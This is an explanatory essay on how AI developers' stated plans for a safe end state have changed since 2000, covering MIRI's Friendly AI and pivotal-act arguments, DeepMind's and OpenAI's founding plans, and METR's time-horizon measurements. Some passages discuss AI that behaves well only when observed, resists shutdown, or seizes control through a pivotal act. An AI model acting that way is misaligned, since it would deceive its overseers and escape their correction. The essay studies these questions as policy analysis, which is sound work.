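# How AI developers' stated plans for a safe end state have changed, 2000 to 2026

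## What an end-state plan is and how to judge one

An end-state plan is an AI developer's stated account of how the world becomes and stays safe once very capable AI exists. The developers covered here are frontier developers, meaning companies and institutes that build, or set out to build, the most capable general AI systems of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since 2000, such groups have warned that the technology they were working towards could do catastrophic harm, and they have given several quite different explanations of why building it would still turn out well.

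All of those explanations face the same difficulty. A company could make its own AI safe and the world could still be unsafe. Its competitors hire from the same universities, buy similar chips and read much of the same research, so sooner or later one of them can probably build something as powerful, and that competitor is not obliged to take the same care. A thief might also copy the finished model and strip out its safeguards. In either case, a dangerous system could exist alongside the safe one.

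Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Developers define AGI differently, so it can be unclear when a company's promise to do something "at AGI" would take effect. OpenAI's definition includes a standard of economic work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) left open whether OpenAI's model met that standard, even though one of its two scores on this reasoning test was nearly perfect.

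Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. Unchecked behavior is the hard part, because a system that behaves well only when observed will still pass its tests.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, has begun to show up in measurements. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by the central estimate, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the gain. This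 acceleration matters for an end-state plan mainly because it leaves less time for everything else the plan requires.

### Plans and safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company policy that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards required at each. Readers often mistake it for the company's end-state plan. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Anthropic's framework at the time, for example, required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR found that eight of the twelve policies also included conditions under which the company would halt development.

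In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI and offer its benefits to states that join. Whatever its merits, this proposal describes where the world ends up and what happens to those who would build the technology differently. The weapons threshold, by contrast, covers Anthropic's next model. If a rival trains an equally capable model without safeguards, the danger remains even when Anthropic follows its framework fully.

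The two also differ in legal standing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires what it calls "large frontier developers" to write, publish and comply with a framework, but it does not require them to have an end-state plan.

### The answers developers have given

The earliest plan was for one careful project to build powerful AI before anyone else and use it for a pivotal act, a single large action that stops others from building a catastrophic system. Later developers hoped to lead by example, with a safety-minded company at the front of the market putting pressure on its rivals to copy its practices. Others proposed having AI do the alignment research, with each generation of systems helping to make the next one safe. In another family of plans, which includes Amodei's coalition, democracies hold a lead large enough to set the terms for everyone else. Some developers would rather use AI to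 build defences, such as more secure software, faster than attackers can use it to do damage. The newest plan is pacing, in which everyone slows the advance of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

These proposals deal with the careless competitor in different ways. A pivotal act removes the competitor's ability to build the system, while leadership by example is supposed to change the competitor's mind. Defences don't stop the competitor, but are meant to make the result survivable. Automated alignment research does none of these things by itself. It might produce a method for making AI safe, but somebody still has to get a company that finds the method slow or expensive to adopt it. Pacing provides more time, and its advocates still need to explain what the time is for.

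Developers also combine these plans. A company can hold that democracies should lead in AI, that AI should do the alignment research during that lead, and that defences should cover whatever the first two fail to prevent. Combined plans are harder to judge, because when one part fails, the developer can always point to another.

### Five questions to ask of a plan

1. What state of the world are its authors aiming at? "Safe AI" does not settle this. A single company with a monopoly and a worldwide ban are both conceivable end states, and they call for opposite actions today.
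2. What mechanism gets the world there? There should be a chain of steps, each of which could plausibly cause the next.
3. Who must act? Many plans depend on rivals, legislatures or foreign governments doing things to which they have not agreed.
4. What date or event would show that the plan had failed?
5. What happens then? A developer that keeps building after its plan has failed is working without one, whatever its website says.

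This invented sentence is typical of a vague plan: "We will develop advanced AI responsibly and work with others so that it benefits everyone." The end state is universal benefit, which nobody opposes. The mechanism is to "work with others", who are not named. No event could show that the plan had failed, so the company never has to say what it would do in that case. It could race its rivals, merge with them or shut down, and in each case claim to have kept its word.

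Here is a second invented sentence: "By the end of 2029 the six largest developers will admit a joint inspectorate to their data centres and train no model that it has not cleared, so that none of them can build a dangerous system in secret; if any of the six has refused by then, we will stop training larger models and ask our government to impose the rule by law." The end state is a world in which the six largest developers cannot secretly build a dangerous system. The mechanism is inspection and clearance, and all six companies must take part. The plan fails if any of them has refused by the end of 2029, and the author says what it will do in that case.

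It may still be a bad plan. It doesn't cover a seventh developer or a government with a hidden data centre, and a company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival that refused to stop. But readers can find these gaps because the plan is specific enough to check.

There are also reasonable arguments for vagueness. Early developers did not know what kind of system they would build, and a firm promise about a technology nobody understands can commit a developer to the wrong thing. If a company names the exact condition under which it will stop, rivals may also take advantage of that. These arguments partly justify vagueness in a plan written a decade before the technology arrives, but they justify much less of it in a plan from a company that already sells the technology and sets its own research schedule.

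### What different kinds of evidence can prove

A post on a company's website is good evidence of what the company was willing to be held to publicly on that date. It is weak evidence of what the company's leaders believed, since lawyers and communications staff have usually reviewed it, and it is no evidence that anyone acted on it. Companies also revise their pages, so the date of the version matters.

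Executives' personal essays tend to be longer and franker than official documents. They show how the person running the company reasons, often including doubts, but they do not commit the company. Amodei set out his coalition proposal in such an essay, so treating it as Anthropic policy would require a further document in which the company adopts it. Employees' statements are even weaker evidence of company policy. They can establish that people inside disagreed, but not what the company had decided.

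Witnesses before a legislature or a court can be punished for lying and may face a hostile questioner. Their testimony can establish what they claimed to believe or intend. They still choose what to emphasize, and an executive who asks lawmakers for regulation in general terms has not endorsed any particular bill.

The best evidence of motive is emails released in lawsuits, such as those among OpenAI's founders that came out through Elon Musk's case against the company. The writers were addressing colleagues and did not expect the public to read them. But each side in a lawsuit picks the messages that help it, and a founder's email may reflect a bargaining position or a passing mood.

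Finding out whether a developer kept to its plan requires looking at what it released, when it paused, and whom it let in to check. Outside assessments help, within limits that the developer partly controls. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the 2026 assessment of its research, and METR reported that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. The public can therefore read the assessors' conclusion and judge roughly how much of it they have to take on trust.

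### How long a task AI can complete

Most end-state plans refer to how capable AI has become, but "human-level" and "transformative" can mean whatever the author needs, so a measure from outside the companies is useful. The best known is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system completes 50% of the time.

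METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the procedure. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it falls back on estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

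p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p is the chance that the AI succeeds, and a and b are fitted separately for each model. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which happens when a = b·log t.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The person used as the benchmark is new to the project, closer to a freelancer than to an engineer who knows the code. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. When GPT-5's estimated horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

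In the table below, the figures for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 come from METR (2026), which re-estimated them on a larger set of 228 tasks. GPT-3's figure is from METR's older task set. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra is from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news article that credits The Information.

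| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | – |

If a work week is 40 hours, the rise from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra is about 16,000-fold, or fourteen doublings. The estimated pace depends on the period measured. METR put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 but 131 days since 2023, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the latest update. If the trend holds, going from a 40-hour task to a 2,000-hour one, about a working year, would take about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling and more than three years at the original seven.

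The individual time horizons are less certain than the trend. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. By May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

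Equal multiples of task length are not equal increases in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the jump between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within that 2-to-30-minute range, so the later gains are probably more impressive than they look in the table.

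In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer tasks and some that require judgment and can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Faisal adds that the human times for the new set are mostly estimates and that it has few judgment tasks.

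Everyday work inside the companies also seems to be harder for AI than the test tasks. Faisal reports a comparison by the investor and author Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimated the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

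For plans that would hand alignment research to AI, the judgment tasks are probably the more relevant measure, because there is no known correct answer to which experiment is worth running. Models are improving on these tasks too. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, whereas every model was "clearly below" it a year earlier.

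## 2000 to 2022: one careful project acts first

The oldest end-state plan came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old AI theorist, founded in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. On its tax filings up to 2006, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Friendly" meant benevolent by design. The institute's early work centred on "seed AI", which Yudkowsky described in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* as AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself.

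*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the features and cognitive architecture that Yudkowsky thought a benevolent AI would need. The institute began developing a programming language, Flare, to help build one, but cancelled it in 2003. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky was changing his mind about the danger. As a teenager he had believed that a powerful enough self-improving system would turn out well without further help. According to Timelines, he realized between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. From then on, he no longer thought it was enough to build an AI quickly, because the institute had to work out how to give an AI good values before somebody else built one without them.

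People who were around MIRI still disagree about how firmly it meant to build the system itself. Its stated mission softened, and by 2013 it proposed to build a superhuman AI only "as necessary". Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, explained in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that this wording was a compromise. Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or a "functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser hoped that this would prove unnecessary and noted that few people gave a nonprofit much chance of being first. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he expected to learn some strategically important facts only by trying to build the systems.

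The software engineer Wei Dai, who had argued against the plan since 2004, revisited the dispute in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). In the comments, someone who had spent about ten years around MIRI researchers remembered a different strategy: do alignment research, build a field around it, and improve the judgment of the people who would make the big decisions. The documents are good evidence of what Yudkowsky wanted, but weaker evidence that the whole institute still shared his aim after 2013.

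### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would not give him what he wants. The AI would work out what each person would choose with better information and more time to think. It would also model how people would influence one another as they learned, and would act only where the results agreed.

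Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable a person's wish is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are today. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. Preventing something would also take less agreement than making it happen. For example, if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons that nobody alive can follow, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

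He thought of this as a starting procedure, meant mainly to find out what humanity would like to replace it with. He therefore rejected the simpler idea of granting each person their own extrapolated wishes. A collective procedure could later decide to hand everything over to individuals, but individuals acting separately could never rewrite the rules for how their wishes interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

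Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity because he thought the programmers deserved no more say than anyone else, and because he wanted to remove a reason for fighting over who builds it. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely feared getting it wrong, and asked what advice he would give them. Neither side would want the other to write its present beliefs into the AI. He thought extrapolating everyone's wishes was the only policy each side could recommend to the other. He admitted that he did not know whether two careful projects would agree in practice.

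In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) objected that the theory discounted the politics that would come before superintelligence. This gap is serious because governments able to stop or seize such a project would have to tolerate it before seeing any results.

Yudkowsky also considered having the programmers appoint a "Last Judge" as a final check. This broad-minded person would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. But Yudkowsky expected even a very good future to horrify people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800, so the judge might veto a good outcome. He left the matter unsettled and warned that he might scrap the whole theory within a year.

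The plan was unusually specific about the end state but gave little detail on how to reach it. MIRI would raise the money, find the people, solve the technical problems and switch on its superintelligence before anyone else carelessly built one. Yet Yudkowsky also argued that faster computers help only careless developers, who can substitute brute force for understanding, so he thought the race got harder for his side every year.

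### From a sovereign to a single task

The plan became less ambitious in the mid-2010s, around 2016 according to a commenter on Wei Dai's essay who was not very confident of the date. The earlier aim was to build a "sovereign", an AI that acts on its own understanding of our values and accepts no human attempt to stop it. This gave way to a "corrigible" AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off and has just enough skill in science and engineering to stabilize the world. A team of people, perhaps running as computer simulations of human brains, could then solve the full problem without hurrying.

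In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues for abandoning the sovereign because human values are too complicated to teach correctly at the first attempt, and there would be no second. He thought corrigibility less hopeless but still beyond reach, because an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. MIRI had tried and failed to write a coherent mathematical description of an agent that would let people switch it off.

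The narrower plan appears most fully in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), where MIRI reasoned backwards from a good outcome to what people could do at the time. In forward order, the steps run like this:

1. Researchers steer the field towards kinds of AI that people can understand and align.
2. A well-run project gains a lead, and keeps a detailed understanding of how its system solves problems.
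3. It builds "minimal aligned AGI", meaning aligned AGI with no more ability than the job requires.
4. It uses that system to automate a small set of science and engineering tasks.
5. The resulting technology ends the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI.
6. A stable period follows, in which humanity can decide what long-run future it wants.

The 2004 plan relied on the AI to work out what humanity wanted, whereas in the 2017 version people would do this themselves once they were safe. MIRI described the steps as the most likely route to success it could think of, not as its own programme of work. Its research concerned only the beginning of that route, finding out which kinds of AI might be possible to align.

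MIRI said that the project acting first would need strong security, secrecy about its research, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, enough resources, and a lead long enough to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. In its update, MIRI said that no existing project met all of these conditions.

### The argument for a pivotal act

MIRI's fifth step is a pivotal act, and Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* makes the clearest case for needing one.

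1. Several groups reach AGI close together. Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so within two years of the first group gaining the ability to destroy the world, he expected five others to have it. If all the leading companies hold back, weaker ones arrive later.
2. One misaligned system is enough for catastrophe. If a dangerously capable AI is not aligned it kills everyone, and nobody gets to learn from the mistake.
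3. Weak measures do not stop the others. A developer can keep its AI harmless by keeping it weak, but a sponge is harmless too, and owning one does not prevent a rival from building something lethal six months later.
4. Therefore, while only one group or a few have AGI, they must use it for a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky says that no act is both powerful enough to stop every rival and simple enough for a weak, safe AI to perform. If people knew how to stop all the other developers, they could do it today without waiting for AI. They can't, because those developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would try to stop them. The AI would therefore have to find a plan that people could not have found, and people could not fully check it before it was carried out.

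His usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI. He says he does not advocate this. The system would need tiny machines to find chips all over the world, which would make it needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to show the scale of act required, and calls it a mild overestimate. He also uses it to test other people's alignment methods, by asking whether they could align a system capable of shutting down every GPU in the world. In his experience, a proposed method either works only on systems too weak to do that or stops working on systems strong enough.

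Yudkowsky had a second reason for choosing this example. Every pivotal act he knew of was politically unmentionable, and he could honestly deny recommending this one. So MIRI never published the act it would actually choose. Wei Dai writes that Yudkowsky kept the real one secret, and suspects it has the same flaw as the example, which is that everyone would start making new chips the day after the old ones burned. A commenter who had joined discussions at MIRI remembered suggesting that an AI could make billions of dollars, and being told the act had to be much bigger. Outsiders could therefore learn roughly how large the act was, but couldn't judge whether it would work.

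By 2022, Yudkowsky was no longer optimistic about this plan. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he expected it to fail because nobody knew how to align such a powerful system on the first try. He argued that restraint by the big developers would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had published the best-known criticism two months earlier. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022) responds to an argument he had heard from dozens of people, at least a dozen of them serious. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe system. But he disagreed that the first group to succeed should therefore attack the others' hardware.

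His main complaint is that the intention does damage long before anyone can act on it. If a company plans to use AGI to shut down its competitors by hacking them, destroying their equipment, running propaganda against them or threatening to do so, it has to hire people who can tolerate that stance towards the rest of the world. Such people will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions. As the company grows, its staff will start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan, and some will leave and tell others about it. Competitors who learn of the plan will fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. If the company gets powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

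Critch also thought the argument skipped a step, because a company approaching AGI will probably first develop other abilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate the technology. He objected to AI developers being the ones who plan to build the hardware-destroying capability, but not to the capability itself. He wanted humanity to have some means of disabling computers in an emergency, such as a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse.

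Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch called the alternative a "pivotal process" and suggested that many people and institutions could put the world on a safer path through many separate acts. He conceded that coordinating these acts takes more effort, but said this approach may be more practical and would require less extreme risk-taking. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* made the related complaint that the term "pivotal act" encourages people to look for heroic actions, which is mostly not how complex systems become safer.

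The reply to Critch is that he has described what he would like to happen without saying how to bring it about. One commenter on his essay pointed out that people who talk about pivotal acts usually picture a world where most organizations are not worried about AI. Assigning the problem to the United Nations does not help someone who cannot persuade it to care. On this view, supporters of pivotal acts are more pessimistic than Critch about whether evidence will move governments in time, but they have made no logical error. I think that is right about the source of the disagreement, but it does not answer the point about intentions.

 

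Wei Dai adds objections that would hold even if alignment had turned out to be easy. A small team working fast and in secret could not be confident of finding every hidden flaw. Cryptographers have published security proofs for the whole research community to check, and somebody has still found a wrong assumption years later. The plan would also have given a handful of people power to alter the world, which most of the world, if asked, would have refused them. One commenter replied that any project to build superintelligence has these faults, including a large international one, and that a very bad plan may still be the best available. That defence works only if nobody can prevent superintelligence from being built.

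### Why MIRI now asks for a halt

MIRI gave up mainly because its technical research did not succeed, as Wei Dai also says. It began a new, largely confidential research programme in 2017. By the end of 2020 its leaders had too little hope in the programme to keep it as their main effort, and they spent the next two years looking for other plans. MIRI now puts policy and public communication ahead of research, and asks governments for an international halt to developing smarter-than-human AI.

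An international ban is the exception Yudkowsky allowed for in 2022. It would remove the time limit, and nobody would need an aligned AGI to carry it out. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay describes such a ban, perhaps followed by a programme to raise human intelligence, as a pivotal act. If it is one, it differs greatly from burning the world's chips, because governments would have to agree to it openly and keep enforcing it.

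A commenter on Critch's essay had noted that plans assuming less technical ability need more political ability. MIRI's first plan needed an extraordinary technical achievement and almost no political support. Its present plan needs no breakthrough in alignment, but it depends on rival governments that have not agreed to it.

### DeepMind's version

No frontier company has published a pivotal act as its plan. Critch wrote in 2022 that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to support the idea, and that none of the successful research groups he talked to found the argument for it convincing. A company planning one would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of a published plan doesn't show that no founder privately hoped for one. Amodei's coalition proposal also relies on a decisive lead, but democracies would share that lead.

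DeepMind's founders shared the older hope that one careful project would build AGI first. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010. According to an article cited by Wei Dai, Legg first encountered the idea of AGI at a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced the founders to investor Peter Thiel. Wei Dai takes this as evidence that MIRI's plan drew others into the race. A commenter disagrees, arguing that Yudkowsky could have given talks and made introductions without any plan to build an AI, and that Hassabis probably never saw MIRI as a competitor.

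DeepMind's founders summed up their aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, by which they mostly meant problems in science and medicine. This summary didn't cover what would happen if a second company solved intelligence less carefully.

Two further ideas were supposed to make the plan safe. One was an ethics board, which DeepMind's founders got Google to agree to set up when it bought the company in 2014. Google never made public who sat on the board, and outsiders could not tell whether it had restrained anything.

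The other idea was to slow down as AI approached human level. In a 2022 interview for DeepMind's podcast, Hassabis said he had always imagined that developers might pause their efforts to make AI more capable at that point. The world's best scientists and mathematicians would then gather to analyse the systems in detail and perhaps prove things about their limits.

This plan at least has a mechanism, and it requires far less of the AI than a pivotal act does. But somebody has to recognize that the moment has come, and the company's owner has to accept the delay. The leader also needs either a long head start or competitors who agree to stop too. Hassabis's best chance of having that time was for DeepMind to stay well ahead of everyone else. In their emails, OpenAI's founders expressed the fear that it would do so and end up with a monopoly on AGI.

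## 2015 to 2019: OpenAI's founding plan and its Charter

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he wrote, it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Google owned DeepMind, whose founders hoped to build AGI before anyone else. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

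Altman and Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015 as its co-chairs. In its launch post, OpenAI (2015) said the nonprofit would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Backers committed $1 billion, but the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The founders wanted AI to be an extension of individual people's wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (quoted on launch day in Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*).

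### How spreading AI was supposed to make it safe

In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (Levy, 2015), Altman and Musk argued that if many people had powerful AI, they could check the few who misused it. Levy asked whether this would also help a villain. Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs would probably include the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI far stronger than all the others, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) described the aim as preventing "an AI superpower takeover".

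OpenAI's founders thought the danger came from one project dominating, so they believed additional projects made the world safer. MIRI had thought every additional project added danger, because a single careless one was enough to cause a catastrophe.

Their argument depends on defence keeping up with attack. That is most plausible in areas like software security, where the people who maintain a program can run the same AI as the attackers and fix the flaws it finds. It is least plausible for biological weapons. If one person in ten million uses AI to design a pathogen, the others, even with the same AI, still have to detect the outbreak, make a vaccine and distribute it while the disease spreads. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, used the same example and concluded that society needs countermeasures that work against any pathogen.

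The founders also had to assume that people could control their own AIs, since misaligned systems would not keep anyone in check, however many there were. They had to assume that computing power would be spread about as widely as the software, but by 2017 they no longer believed this.

### What the founders wrote in private

OpenAI's openness had limits from the start. Three weeks before the launch, Altman sent an email proposing a bylaw that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. OpenAI (2024) published the email in December 2024, while it was fighting Musk's lawsuit.

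In 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk that as they got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". His reason was that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware, which was the weak point in the founding plan. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI didn't have to share the science. For the time being he still favoured sharing, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) released the exchange in March 2024 to show that Musk had never expected OpenAI to give AGI away.

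OpenAI did hint at this in public before the Charter, writing on its mission page that it expected eventually to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. A careful reader could have seen the change coming, but probably wouldn't have known that the research director had already settled on it within weeks or months of the launch.

The need for hardware led to a bigger change. OpenAI says it realized in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power and billions of dollars a year. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, now its chief scientist, also dates this conclusion to around 2017. Sutskever explained the reasoning in emails that summer. A large cluster of chips had once let a company run many experiments at the same time, a modest advantage, so universities could compete. Now researchers could combine hundreds of chips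 to run one experiment about 100 times larger than a single machine could handle. Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown 10 to 100 times. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware.

He also advised OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to a startup's chips. This is hard to reconcile with the launch post. If AGI takes billions of dollars of equipment, ordinary people can't build it from published papers, and OpenAI was now seeking the kind of lead it had feared Google would have. In July 2017 Greg Brockman, another founder, sketched OpenAI's path as a nonprofit until the end of the year, then a for-profit company making AI and hardware, then a government project, with question marks for the date.

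Once the founders were planning for a single powerful organization, they had to decide who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive of the for-profit, with 50 to 60% of the shares and the right to appoint four directors, while the other founders would appoint a total of three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 people.

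On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that these terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Because they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", they thought it a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. They admitted that the prospect of financial returns had kept them from objecting sooner. Musk ended the talks within minutes and resigned as co-chair the following February.

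OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and picked ones that make Musk look bad. But Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their largest donor by writing this one, which suggests that their fear was real.

### The Charter, clause by clause

In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered that their best asset was the moral high ground. To keep it, he said, they should try to remain a nonprofit, accept a fiduciary duty to humanity, and make clear that they would not destroy the world in a close race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He also believed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years.

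Much of this went into the Charter that OpenAI published that April. It begins with OpenAI's mission, to make sure that everyone benefits from AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The Charter then sets out four principles.

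**Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI promises to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It accepts a primary fiduciary duty to humanity, expects to need substantial resources, and promises to minimize conflicts of interest. This differs from the founders' 2015 plan to distribute AI itself, because people who receive the benefits of someone else's AGI have no means of checking its owner's power.

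**Long-term safety.** OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting others to adopt it. This principle also contains the promise to stop competing, discussed below.

**Technical leadership.** OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, since advocacy alone would not be enough. This is in tension with the worry about racing, because a company that insists on staying ahead gives its competitors a reason to speed up.

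In the Charter's section on cooperative orientation, OpenAI promises to work with other institutions and to provide public goods. It expects to publish less because of safety and security concerns, but it also expects sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The expectation of publishing less made Sutskever's 2016 view official.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI feared that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but it suggested that the promise would typically take effect once the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success" within two years.

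The idea has merit because two careful developers in a close race may both cut corners, even though each would rather see the other win than have anyone build an unsafe system. If one of them will reliably yield, the leader can spend time on safety without risking its lead. The promise also specifies both an event and a response to it, which most end-state plans do not. However, it doesn't address the case that had worried MIRI, in which a careless developer is in the lead.

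Anthropic is the obvious rival on which to test the clause in 2026. The first difficulty is deciding whether it qualifies. OpenAI did not appoint a judge or define "value-aligned", so OpenAI would decide, and its staff and investors would lose the most by saying yes. OpenAI could reject any rival over a sincere disagreement about safety methods. A rival that knows this can't rely on the promise when making plans, so the promise loses most of its value.

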